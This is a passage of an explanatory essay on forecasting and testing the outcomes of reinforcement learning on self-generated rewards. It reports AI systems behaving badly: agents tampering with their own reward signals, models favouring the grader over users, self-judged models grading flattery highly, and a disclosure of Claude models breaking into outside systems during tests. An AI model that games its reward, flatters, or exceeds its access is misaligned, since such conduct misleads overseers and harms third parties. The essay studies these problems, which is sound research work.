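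It seems wrong either to assume that every trained policy wants reward or to rule out that some do. For majority voting, whether a policy wants reward matters more for predicting what the system will do in new situations than for predicting whether its accuracy will collapse, since accuracy can collapse without any motive. A policy that wanted reward would have a reason to edit its stored grades if it got access to them, while a policy with narrow habits might leave them alone, even if the two had behaved identically throughout training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes this general point, and adds that the behavioral selection model leaves out how an AI's motives might change when it reflects on them. We can't determine from theory alone how common reward-seeking is, but researchers have begun to measure it in trained language models.

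### Curiosity and the noisy television

Curiosity rewards show how a signal can have a predictable endpoint that designers still overlook. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, gave agents a reward for being surprised:

$$r_t=\big\|f(x_t,a_t)-\phi(x_{t+1})\big\|^2$$

Here $f$ is the agent's prediction after seeing $x_t$ and taking action $a_t$, and $\phi(x_{t+1})$ is a compressed description of what it sees next. If what comes next is partly random, with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the average reward is

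$$\mathbb{E}[r_t]=\|f-m\|^2+\sigma^2$$

Learning shrinks the first term, because the agent's predictions get closer to the mean, but it can't reduce the second. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) uses the standard names, epistemic for uncertainty that more data can remove and aleatoric for uncertainty that it can't.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 5 the first time it visits a room, and the reward halves with each later visit, while watching a television that shows random static always gives a reward of 1. The first three visits to a room give 5, 2.5 and 1.25, but the fourth gives only 0.625. An agent that always chooses the largest reward therefore visits every room three times, then watches the television forever.

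This conclusion follows from the reward formula and the presence of a television alone, yet ordinary tests could easily miss it. Burda and colleagues tested curiosity in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, without giving the agents any points for playing well. With one type of description $\phi$, the curious agents outscored random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games. They learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at arranging levels so that curiosity leads players forward. A developer who looked only at these scores would have had good reason to think that rewarding surprise was a safe substitute for rewarding progress.

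When researchers put a television in a maze and let the agent change the channel, learning slowed drastically, though some agents still found the goal. The self-generated reward made watching television attractive, but it didn't guarantee that every run would end with the agent watching it.

According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Schmidhuber proposed a remedy for this problem in 1991: rewarding a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. A later method tried to ignore everything the agent couldn't affect. This dealt with background noise but failed when the agent held the TV's remote control, because the agent could then affect the noise.

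The next method, random network distillation, asks the agent to predict the output of a fixed random network for each observation. The observation fully determines that output, so the agent can in principle learn to predict it. But static keeps producing new images, for which the agent's predictions remain poor. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) found that, in a maze where the agent could watch static at any time, this method still gave its highest rewards for doing so. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent using this method spent roughly two to four times as long in a noisy room as an agent using a rival method. Yet the noise reduced its success rate only slightly more, by about 11 per cent compared with 8 per cent for the rival.

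Hou and colleagues described the problem as still open and returned to rewarding learning progress. Their agent trains a second network to estimate how large its prediction error would have been before the latest update. Its reward is the logarithm of that estimate minus the logarithm of its current error. Static stays as unpredictable as before, so it earns about zero reward on average and the agent has no incentive to keep watching it. However, the agent's final behaviour becomes harder to forecast, because once it has learned everything it can, the reward is about zero everywhere and no longer favours any particular behaviour.

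### Incentives and outcomes

Incentive analysis can fail as a forecast even in a small, fully specified task. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave simulated agents three "needs", each starting at 0.5 and growing over time. The agents' total drive $D$ was the sum of the squares of these needs, so it started at 0.75, and any reduction in drive earned a reward. Without discounting, the rewards over an episode of $T$ steps add up to

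$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(D_t-D_{t+1})=D_0-D_T\le 0.75$$

Tampering cannot get past this limit, so the signal looks safe. The agents also earned a reward of up to 1 for finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. Metoyer then added an action that reset all the needs to zero.

The best plan is to press the reset once or twice and still finish the task. On each of 200 sampled layouts, such a plan earned at least 1.46, about twice what an agent could earn without finishing. Yet agents trained with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, solved the task in only 2 of 80 runs when the reset was available, compared with 71 of 80 runs with the same seeds when it was not.

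The failed agents pressed the reset button on about 6 to 27 per cent of steps, depending on the settings, compared with 14 per cent for an agent acting at random. Their policies stayed close to random overall. They kept their needs low and never learned the task. Someone who correctly worked out the incentives would have predicted a little tampering followed by success.

Penalising each press of the reset helped, but the optimal plan was a poor guide to how large to make the penalty. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, the agents solved the task in 3 of 20 runs, and with 0.1 they solved it in all 20. In a simplified version of the task, an optimal agent solved it at every penalty size, and stopped pressing altogether above about 0.011.

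Metoyer also tried to predict a different exploit, in which agents without the reset repeatedly dropped and picked up the key to relieve the same need. A formula estimated how tempting this would be from how fast the needs grew, how much the agent discounted later rewards and how much weight the needs had. In the baseline setting, 7 of 10 runs developed the habit. Heavier discounting should have cut that to between 0 and 2, but it stayed at 7. When Metoyer slowed the growth of the needs and raised their weight to keep the predicted temptation the same, none of the 10 runs developed the habit.

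## Can the end state be forecast before training or early in the run?

Metoyer's forecasts, based on the reward formula, failed. Other researchers base their forecasts on the model, measuring what it already does or how it behaves in a short trial run. Their best results are in predicting average scores. Forecasts of traits are newer and mostly assume that changes in the learner do not affect how it is graded.

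### Using collapse as a test

He and colleagues measure how long a model can train on its own majority votes before it collapses. They record the step at which fewer than 1 per cent of the rewards agree with those an answer key would have given, and call it the Model Collapse Step. In their view, a model that collapses later has a better "prior", meaning that its initial confidence is a better guide to whether it is right.

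He and colleagues tested the idea on seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, three models collapsed at steps 14, 19 and 22, and the other four at steps 112, 128, 172 and 195. They also trained each model on true answers for one pass through the DAPO dataset and measured its gain on AIME 2024. The models that had taken longer to collapse generally gained more.

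The measure therefore forecasts how much a model would benefit from training with an answer key. That helps a developer choose which model to train, but it doesn't forecast how a self-rewarded system will end up.

He and colleagues put the total for the trial runs of all seven models at 1.19 billion tokens (the words and word fragments a model processes), against 6.66 billion for full training with true answers, a 5.6-fold reduction. The reduction is smallest for the models a developer would most want, because those models take longest to collapse. At 32 problems per step, the first model to collapse had processed 448 problems, about a thirty-eighth of a full run, and the last had processed 6,240, more than a third.

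### Does it need labels?

He et al. list the measure as needing no correct answers. The training needs none, but collapse is defined by comparing each reward with the correct one, so someone must have the answers to at least some of the problems.

Agreement in this comparison can also be higher when the model does worse. In the 17 × 24 example, the four rollouts ending in 398 are wrongly rewarded, and the three ending in 408 are wrongly denied a reward. Only the rollout ending in 418 gets the right reward, which is zero, so agreement is one in eight. If two rollouts had ended in 398 and the other six in six different wrong answers, agreement would be six in eight, although the model never found the right answer. Agreement falls below 1 per cent only when a wrong answer wins the vote on almost every question and hardly any rollouts give a different wrong answer. A model that has become almost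 unanimous on wrong answers meets this condition.

A developer without labels can't tell from unanimity alone whether a model has settled on wrong answers, because a model that settles on correct answers is unanimous too. Counting how often the same answer wins on different questions might work better. That would catch a model that answers 0 to everything, but not one that settles on a different wrong answer for each question.

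### How far seven models carry

Seven models is a small sample for a general rule. Even if the measured correlation between collapse step and later gain were 0.9, the true value could plausibly lie between about 0.46 and 0.99. The collapse steps also fall into two clusters, with nothing between 22 and 112, so a measure that only separated weak models from strong ones would produce much of the same correlation. Models from the same family are also not really independent.

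He and colleagues also found that Qwen3-1.7B stayed stable much longer than the larger Qwen3-4B, and that a 3-billion-parameter version of OctoThinker, a Llama model with extra mathematical training, outlasted the 8-billion version by about 40 steps. Ranking by collapse step would put these pairs in the wrong order unless the smaller models also gain more from true answers.

The most useful finding for self-rewarded training may be that the ranking of the seven models stayed fairly stable when He and colleagues changed the number of rollouts and the number of problems per update. A quick, aggressive run might therefore show which of several models would collapse first in a slower run. It wouldn't show when they would collapse, because a change of settings moved the collapse of Qwen3-1.7B-Base by nearly 1,000 steps.

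The case for the measure's predictive power rests on the experiments. He et al. also ground it in their Theorem 1, saying that the measure captures the point at which amplification turns from helpful to harmful. However, the theorem contains no such point, because it describes a steady approach to one answer per question, and whether that helps depends on which answer it is.

### Pass@k and entropy

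The usual way to judge a model's potential without training it is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

He et al. used the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 to forecast the gain from training on true answers, and found it less reliable than the collapse step. This may be because pass@256 gives nearly full credit for correct answers that training rarely samples. A correct answer with a probability of 1 per cent appears at least once in 256 attempts 92 per cent of the time, but in only about 8 per cent of training groups of eight rollouts. It can be rewarded only when it appears, and under majority vote it would almost never win.

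Pass@16 is an even less reliable guide to how much a model can improve when the questions are multiple-choice. With four options, random guessing gets a pass@16 of 99 per cent, so a model with no knowledge of the subject appears to have a lot of room to improve.

Entropy is an unreliable alternative because it measures how varied a policy's answers are, but not which are right. Majority voting can therefore send two policies with the same entropy to opposite endpoints. Higher entropy gives a policy more answers to choose from, but does not necessarily delay collapse. In He and colleagues' comparison of Qwen and Llama models, the base model in each family started with higher entropy than the fine-tuned one and collapsed sooner.

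### Qwen and Llama

No single stage of earlier training kept models stable in both the Qwen and Llama families, so forecasters can't rely on training stage to predict stability. He et al. compared base models, models with extra mathematical training, models fine-tuned on worked solutions and instruction-tuned models in each family. Among the Qwen models, the mathematical and fine-tuned versions kept a majority-vote reward between 0.3 and 0.6, while the base and instruction-tuned versions reached 1.0 by about step 180. All the Llama models collapsed, first the base model, then the mathematical, fine-tuned and instruction-tuned versions in that order.

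Instruction tuning coincided with the longest survival in one model family and with early saturation in the other, so a rule learned from Llama would have given the wrong forecast for Qwen.

He and colleagues conclude that Qwen models are fundamentally more stable, but model size may also explain the difference. Most of the Qwen models in this comparison had 1.5 billion parameters and most of the Llama models had 8 billion, and smaller models were more stable in the same experiments. DeepSeek also built the fine-tuned Qwen model from Qwen's mathematical version, not from the base model in the comparison. He and colleagues note concerns that some models had seen test problems during their original training, which could make a model's votes look more trustworthy than they would be on new questions.

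### Forecasting which traits will spread

A developer may care less about a model's average score than about whether it will become more sycophantic. Forecasts of such traits use mathematics from population genetics. A behaviour spreads if replies that show it receive higher rewards than replies that don't, and how far it spreads depends on how common it was at the start.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a language model called Beam, uses a replicator equation of this sort to forecast the results of reinforcement learning from the checkpoint that precedes it. With advantages standardised as in GRPO, the share $q$ of replies that show a trait changes at the rate

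$$\frac{dq}{dt}=\kappa\eta\,q(1-q)\,\frac{\bar r_{1}-\bar r_{0}}{\sigma_R}$$

Here $\bar r_1$ is the average reward of replies with the trait, $\bar r_0$ is the average reward of replies without it, and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of rewards within a group. The learning constant $\kappa\eta$ is a property of the training recipe, and developers can estimate it from one run.

Suppose that flattering replies earn 0.6 on average and other replies 0.5, that $\sigma_R$ is 0.5 and that $\kappa\eta$ is 0.1 per batch. The log-odds of flattery then rise by 0.02 per batch, as long as those numbers stay the same:

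| Flattering replies at the start | After 100 batches | After 200 batches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 5% |
| 1% | 7% | 36% |
| 10% | 45% | 86% |

The reward is the same in every row. A developer who knew only what the grader rewards could predict that flattery would increase, but not whether it would stay rare or become the normal way of answering. Geodesic focuses its research on the checkpoint before reinforcement learning for much the same reason.

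Applied to the average reward $R$, the same update gives an even simpler formula:

$$\frac{dR}{dt}=\kappa\eta\,\sigma_R$$

Reward rises only while some replies still score better than others. The Beam developers fitted the constant on one run and used it to predict the gain in each component of the reward across 318 runs. Predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79, higher than that of a forecast based on pass@k alone. The developers then used such forecasts to design filters and reward changes that suppressed habits like template-heavy replies and needless formatting.

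A correlation of 0.79 accounts for about 62 per cent of the variation, which is impressive for a formula with one fitted number. But the result concerns rewards, so it covers a harmful trait only if some part of the reward measures that trait.

Rare traits are harder to forecast even if the equation is right. If one reply in 1,000 shows a trait, 10,000 rollouts contain about ten examples. If their rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average has a standard error of about 0.16. That is larger than the advantage of 0.1 in the example, so the developer couldn't reliably tell whether the trait would grow or shrink.

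### Trait Selection Decomposition

The simple equation also doesn't account for traits that spread because training rewards something else. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026), from Apollo Research and collaborators, addresses this with Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the different training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can act on the cause. The researchers checked the framework against real training runs in several reinforcement learning pipelines.

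A decomposition is useful because the right fix depends on where a behaviour comes from. Suppose a coding model's flattering replies happen to contain better code. Flattery then grows even though the grader neither rewards nor penalises it. Either telling the grader to penalise flattery or teaching the model to write good code without it would work. If flattery had instead spread from a separate set of training conversations, neither change to the coding tasks would address the source.

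*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a study of how reinforcement learning with checkable answers narrows a model's range of strategies, includes such indirect effects in its equation. The equation also has the replicator form, but each solution's growth rate is a sum over all the solutions the model produces, including those to other problems. The contribution of each solution in the sum depends on how common it is, how well it scores and how strongly an update on it affects the solution whose growth is being calculated. Two noise terms account for the choice of problems and the sampling of rollouts.

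The carry-over between solutions depends on the current weights, so it can change at every step. The equation explains how a trait can grow without ever being rewarded, but anyone using it to forecast would have to assume that the carry-over measured at the start remains a fair guide later.

### Reward-seeking and varied training

Motives are harder to forecast than visible habits, because different motives can produce the same replies. The behavioural selection model, used earlier to compare a coding agent's motives, bases the forecast on how likely a motive was before training and how strongly training favours it. This resembles Bayesian updating, in which evidence shifts an initial probability.

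Forecasters can often work out whether a system that pursued a given goal would earn reward by doing so. Predicting which of the rewarded motives training will produce is mostly guesswork. General motives may be simpler for a network to represent, narrow habits are faster to act on, and there are far more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward. These considerations favour different motives, and the model provides no common scale for weighing them.

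*Physics of RL* turns part of this into a toy scaling law. In each training environment, let $p$ be the probability that the model reasons about how to please the grader, $s$ its average reward when it does and $l$ its average reward when it relies on skills specific to that environment. The expected reward is

$$R=p\,s+(1-p)\,l$$

Reward-seeking gains on the local skills while $s$ is greater than $l$, but those skills also improve and may catch up. The essay's main result is that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it takes for it to win. The boundary between where it wins and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

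A rough calculation shows where such a line can come from. Suppose that reward-seeking transfers perfectly between $n$ similar environments and local skills don't transfer at all. If training follows the gradient of $R$ and $p$ is small, $p$ grows at a rate of about $n\,p^2(s-l)$. Let $G$ be the gap $s-l$ added up over the time until local skills catch up. Integrating shows that reward-seeking takes off before then if

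$$n>\frac{1}{p_0\,G}$$

where $p_0$ is its initial probability. If $G=10$ and the model starts by reasoning about the grader in one rollout in 1,000, about 100 environments are enough. At one in 10,000, it takes about 1,000.

Spreading a fixed amount of training over more environments also favours reward-seeking in this calculation, because the system gets less practice in each one and its local skills take longer to catch up.

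The formula is not a useful forecast because developers can't measure its inputs precisely enough in advance. For example, if a developer examines 1,000 rollouts and finds no reward-seeking, $p_0$ could still be anywhere from zero to 0.3 per cent, so the critical number of environments could be anywhere from a few dozen to infinity.

Evidence from real models is mixed. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning and used synthetic documents to teach them that their grader rewarded one thing and their users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The toy law is consistent with both results,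 since Olmo's training might have been too narrow or its initial tendency too weak. Without measurements of either, the law can only explain the difference after the fact.

### When the learner is the grader

The replicator equations treat the reward for a given reply as fixed. If a self-judge changes during training, the average reward can also change because the same replies get different grades. Writing $r(y,t)$ for the grade that reply $y$ would get at time $t$, the formula gains a second term:

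$$\frac{dR}{dt}=\kappa\eta\,\sigma_R+\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial r(y,t)}{\partial t}\right]$$

The second term is zero with an answer key, but with a self-judge it could be large even if the replies stay the same, for instance because the judge has become more lenient. One could then forecast the rise in reward perfectly and still know little about the quality of the work.

Under majority vote, the second term vanishes as long as the most common answer to each question stays the same. The reward is then easy to forecast, since it climbs towards 1. But it also climbs towards 1 when a model settles on wrong answers, so even an accurate forecast of the reward is nearly useless for predicting whether the final answers will be correct.

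A trait's advantage may depend on how common the trait is, which makes it harder to forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that a model judging its own replies scores flattering ones higher than others if more than 5 per cent of its replies flatter, and lower otherwise. A model that starts at 6 per cent becomes steadily more flattering, while one that starts at 4 per cent stops flattering. A forecaster who measured the advantage of flattery in the first model and applied it to the second would predict a change in the wrong direction.

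The toy law for reward-seeking has the same problem. It requires a winning strategy to work across every environment, and the policy that always answers 0 meets this requirement under majority vote. But that policy earns reward only once 0 is already winning votes, so a greater variety of environments doesn't help it until something else has made it common.

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes what may be an extreme case. Qwen3.5-2B answered questions, mostly about itself, and then chose its own reward from 0 to 9 without any criteria. Zhong trained it this way 60 times, each with a different random seed and for 600 steps. Half the runs used a prompt inviting the model to shape itself, and half used a plain request for a grade. All runs started from the same model and used the same questions in the same order.

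Each run produced a model that behaved differently. Some models claimed human-like feelings, one presented itself as a Party loyalist, and another produced incoherent strings of hyphenated words. One praised its own reply as a "complete and well-structured draft" worth full marks. The untrained model had always identified itself as Qwen3.5, but trained versions gave identities ranging from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China. Zhong calls this a toy project. Some of the apparent claims to consciousness came from models that answered "yes" to almost anything.

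A forecast based only on the starting model would have been the same for every seed within each half of the experiment. It might have given useful estimates, such as the share of runs likely to end with a model that claimed feelings, but it couldn't have identified which run would produce the Party loyalist.

The standardisation in GRPO may have contributed to the spread. If 15 of the 16 rollouts in a group get a 9 and one gets an 8, the 8 has an advantage of about −3.9. A stray difference of one point therefore has a large effect on the update, and if the update also shifts the judge, the difference may persist. Zhong didn't test this explanation. A 2-billion-parameter model with no grading criteria is also very different from Kimi K2, which has rubrics and an externally trained critic.

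### Is prediction impossible in principle?

Some computer scientists hold that better measurements can't solve the problem, because predicting what an advanced AI system will do is mathematically impossible. Their arguments often start from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, such as "never recommends a lethal dose". It shows that no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

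The proof builds on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. If a perfect dose-checker existed, we could use it to find out whether any program $P$ stops. We could write a new program that first runs $P$ silently and then recommends a lethal dose. The new program is safe exactly when $P$ never stops, so the dose-checker would solve Turing's problem, which is impossible.

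The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem as a reason nobody can test arbitrary programs for safety. In 2021, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used a construction similar to the one above to argue that no algorithm can guarantee the containment of a superintelligent system.

These arguments are correct about arbitrary programs, but a developer has to assess a particular program, and many are easy to check. A program that prints 0 and stops never recommends a lethal dose. A working filter that allows only doses below a safe limit gives the same guarantee for a language model, whatever the network does. The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but a developer can build only programs that can be checked.

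The proof also relies on programs that can run forever. A frozen language model has a finite number of weights stored at finite precision, accepts prompts up to a maximum length and stops after a maximum number of words. In principle, someone could feed it every possible prompt and calculate the probability of every possible reply, so questions about its behaviour are mathematically decidable.

This doesn't help in practice, because there are too many inputs to check. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about $10^{103}$ prompts of 20 tokens, more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. Some methods avoid trying every input, but Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

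A training run is also finite, so a developer with the starting weights, the data, the random seed and hardware that reproduces every calculation exactly can determine the final policy by carrying out the run, but that isn't a forecast. Provably, no algorithm can take vastly less time than running an arbitrary program to determine whether it stops within a given number of steps. This result is again about arbitrary programs, so it doesn't rule out shortcuts for particular kinds of run. The Beam forecasts are one such shortcut, and they predict one aspect of one family of runs fairly well.

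The idealised theorem comes closer to applying to an agent with tools, growing memory and no time limit. Even then, whether the agent will delete a backup within the next hour is a finite question, though the answer may depend on what users and other programs do in that hour.

Yampolskiy also has an argument that doesn't need Rice's theorem. Someone who could predict every move of a superior chess player could play equally well, so a less intelligent observer can't predict exactly what a more intelligent system will do. This is persuasive for specific moves but doesn't apply to coarser forecasts, since anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat a beginner. It also assumes an unaided observer, whereas a developer can run a copy of the system.

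The word "unpredictable" therefore covers several different obstacles:

| Task | Status | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Determine for every possible program whether it will ever do harm | Impossible | Rice's theorem |
| Check every prompt that one frozen language model can accept | Possible in principle, infeasible | Number of prompts |
| Say which way a near-tie will fall before the seed is known | Only a probability is possible | Sampling noise |
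| Forecast from the starting model how often a trait will take over under a self-judged reward | Not yet done | Nobody knows how the judge's preferences will move |

Researchers could start on the last task without a new theorem by using an experiment like Zhong's, because 60 runs from one model are enough to estimate how often a common outcome occurs. They could estimate the judge's preferences at several stages of the first 20 runs, publish forecasts for the other 40, and compare those forecasts with the simple guess that every trait will stay at its starting level.

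## What can testing before deployment show, and what does it miss?

A developer who can't forecast how a training run will end can still finish the run, freeze the policy and test it. If the policy passes every test, simple statistics give a limit on how often it might still fail. A few thousand passed tests are enough to support a failure rate of at most one in a thousand, but testing for the rates expected of aircraft would take longer than any developer could wait.

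### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails each test with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that it passes $n$ tests in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a failure rate of $p$ at 95 per cent confidence, a developer needs enough tests that a system this bad would pass them all at most 5 per cent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

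If a system passes all $n$ tests, the developer can claim with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about $3/n$. For a thousand tests, that limit is 0.3 per cent. The 3 appears because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3.00, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. A single failure raises the limit to about $4.7/n$, so the developer needs 58 per cent more tests to make the same claim.

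The rule also applies to hours of operation. Aircraft designers commonly aim for no more than one failure per billion hours in systems whose failure could cause a crash. Supporting that figure takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, which is 340,000 years for one system or 340 years for a thousand copies running side by side.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing that a self-driving car is at least as safe would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If deaths occur, showing that the cars are 20 per cent safer than people would take about 5 billion miles, or more than 200 years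 with the same fleet.

"95 per cent confidence" means that a system with a failure rate at or above the limit would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of a clean record. It doesn't mean that the system has a 95 per cent chance of being safe enough. Suppose developers submit 100 designs, of which 10 are extremely safe and 90 have a failure rate exactly at the limit. All 10 safe designs pass, but so do four or five of the others, so about three in ten of the designs that pass are not safe enough.

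Two papers from 1993 argued that conventional software cannot feasibly be tested for long enough to confirm a very low failure rate. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that redundancy does not avoid this problem. If two separately written programs each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in any hour, and their failures are independent, both should fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so the failures may not be independent. Measuring how often the programs fail together means running them together, which takes as long as testing a single program for the same failure rate.

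Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a clean record implies about the future. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, the chance that a system with $t$ failure-free hours will survive another $s$ hours is

$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

If the only evidence about a system is that it has run for a year without failing, it has an even chance of failing during the next year. Anyone much more confident that it will keep working must be relying on evidence from outside the test.

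### How much earlier evidence can help

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to add outside evidence. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a complete probability distribution over possible failure rates, which few engineers could justify. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a few beliefs they can defend. Of all the distributions that fit those beliefs, the calculation then uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

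Let $\theta$ be the assessor's confidence, before testing, that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal $\varepsilon$. Let $p$ be the higher rate that the tests have to rule out. For a clean record, the least favourable distribution places probability $\theta$ on $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $p$. After $n$ failure-free miles, confidence that the rate is no higher than $p$ is

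$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Setting this to 0.95 and solving for $n$ gives approximately

$$n\approx\frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{19\,(1-\theta)}{\theta}\right)$$

Zhao and colleagues take the human death rate as $p$ and a rate a hundred times lower as the goal. The formula then gives these distances:

| Confidence in the goal before testing | Death-free miles needed |
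|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

Strong earlier evidence cuts Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles by three-quarters, while serious doubt nearly doubles it. With this method, no amount of driving can support a claim more ambitious than the engineering goal.

The 90 per cent also needs evidence to support it. Zhao and colleagues suggest drawing that evidence from simple backup systems in the car that contain no machine learning, which engineers can check by conventional means, and from a record of how often similar systems turned out to be as safe as their designers believed. A policy trained on its own verdicts has no comparable record. Given how many of the long runs described earlier collapsed, 10 per cent would be easier to defend than 90 for such a policy without a separate safety system.

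### Where the assumptions fail

These calculations assume that the tests resemble real use, that their results are independent, that users get the system the testers examined, and that somebody notices every failure. Training on self-generated signals makes all of these assumptions less reliable.

Developers often use self-generated rewards because they lack answer keys, and without answer keys they also lack good tests. They may test a system that gives medical advice on exam questions because those have agreed answers, even though patients ask different questions. Suppose one request in 1,000 is of a kind missing from the tests, and the system fails on a tenth of those. It will fail on about one request in 10,000, but even a million tests without that kind of request would not reveal these failures.

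Sharpening makes test replies less independent of one another. Suppose training has made the policy always give the same reply to the same prompt. A developer who tries 100 prompts 100 times each and sees no failures then has only 100 observations, and can only claim a failure rate below 3 per cent. Treating all 10,000 replies as independent would wrongly put the limit at 0.03 per cent.

If a system keeps learning after testing, its clean test record applies only to an earlier version. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much more testing an update requires, using the example of a car whose first version has driven the necessary 69 million miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. At 99 per cent confidence, it needs another 19 million miles without a death, and at 80 per cent, about 170 million. The new version can need more miles than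 the first because the assessor had direct evidence that the first version met its goal, but has only a comparison for the second. A model that updates itself every day on its own majority votes would need a new assessment of this kind every day.

Even a frozen system's test record can mislead if the developer used those tests to choose the system. Self-rewarded runs often improve and then deteriorate, so developers have good reason to save many versions and pick one. If 20 versions all have true failure rates exactly at the limit, and their test results are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass a test at the 95 per cent confidence level. The version that passes therefore needs a fresh test to check whether its failure rate is below the limit.

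If checkers notice only a fraction $d$ of failures, a clean record supports only the weaker claim that the failure rate is below $3/(dn)$, instead of $3/n$. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how hard failures can be to notice. After a scan of about 141,000 test transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems. The scan missed a fourth case, from January 2026, which staff found in August. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million for closer reading and found no other case as serious.

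All four break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside company, where a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In most of the other transcripts, the models had no comparable opportunity, so it would be wrong to put the rate of such break-ins at four in 481 million.

### When the judge was also the reward

For essays and advice, it is tempting to let the trained model mark its own tests. But if the same judgement served as the reward, a pass means very little. A pass is evidence of quality only if good answers pass more often than bad ones:

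$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{bad})}$$

Suppose that a fifth of a model's answers are bad at first, and that its judge passes every good answer and one in ten bad ones. A good answer is then ten times as likely to pass as a bad one, so a pass raises the odds that an answer is good from 4:1 to 40:1. Training rewards answers that pass, so the model gradually stops producing the bad answers that the judge catches. It keeps producing the bad answers that the judge misses, because they earn full reward. Once every answer passes, good and bad answers are equally likely to pass, so a pass is no longer evidence that an answer is good.

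If training removed only the answers that the judge rejected, about 2.4 per cent of the remaining answers would be bad, but the model's own test would show none. The true share could be much higher, because the judge gives the errors it misses the same reward as good work. Llama's inflated grades in Africa and Ting's summarising experiment are extreme cases of this. Agreement among rollouts is no better a test after majority-vote training, because the model was rewarded for that agreement.

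Using a different model as the judge helps if it makes different mistakes. But models trained on much the same text may share blind spots, which is the problem Butler and Finelli raised. Finding out whether they do requires checking a sample of answers by other means, which is practical for moderate failure rates. If experts check 300 randomly chosen answers and find no errors, that supports the claim that the error rate is below 1 per cent.

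### Searching for failures

Testers can look for conditions that cause failures instead of waiting for them to happen. Suppose a car meets another vehicle at an icy junction on one trip in 10,000 and crashes in one of every 1,000 such meetings. Ordinary driving would produce one of these crashes per 10 million trips. A simulator that creates only these meetings would produce one per 1,000 tests.

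Testers can convert the result back to a rate for ordinary use. If $P(x)$ is how often situation $x$ occurs in use and $Q(x)$ is how often it occurs in the tests, the failure rate in use is

$$p=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\!\left[\mathbf{1}[\text{failure}]\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right]$$

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Shuo Feng and colleagues trained the simulated traffic around a vehicle to create dangerous situations. This let them estimate accident rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. Because the simulation makes dangerous situations more common than they are on real roads, each crash has to be given less weight. If icy junctions come up 10,000 times more often in the simulation, for example, each crash at one counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash. The estimate is reliable only if the real-world probability of each situation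 is known and the search reaches every situation that matters.

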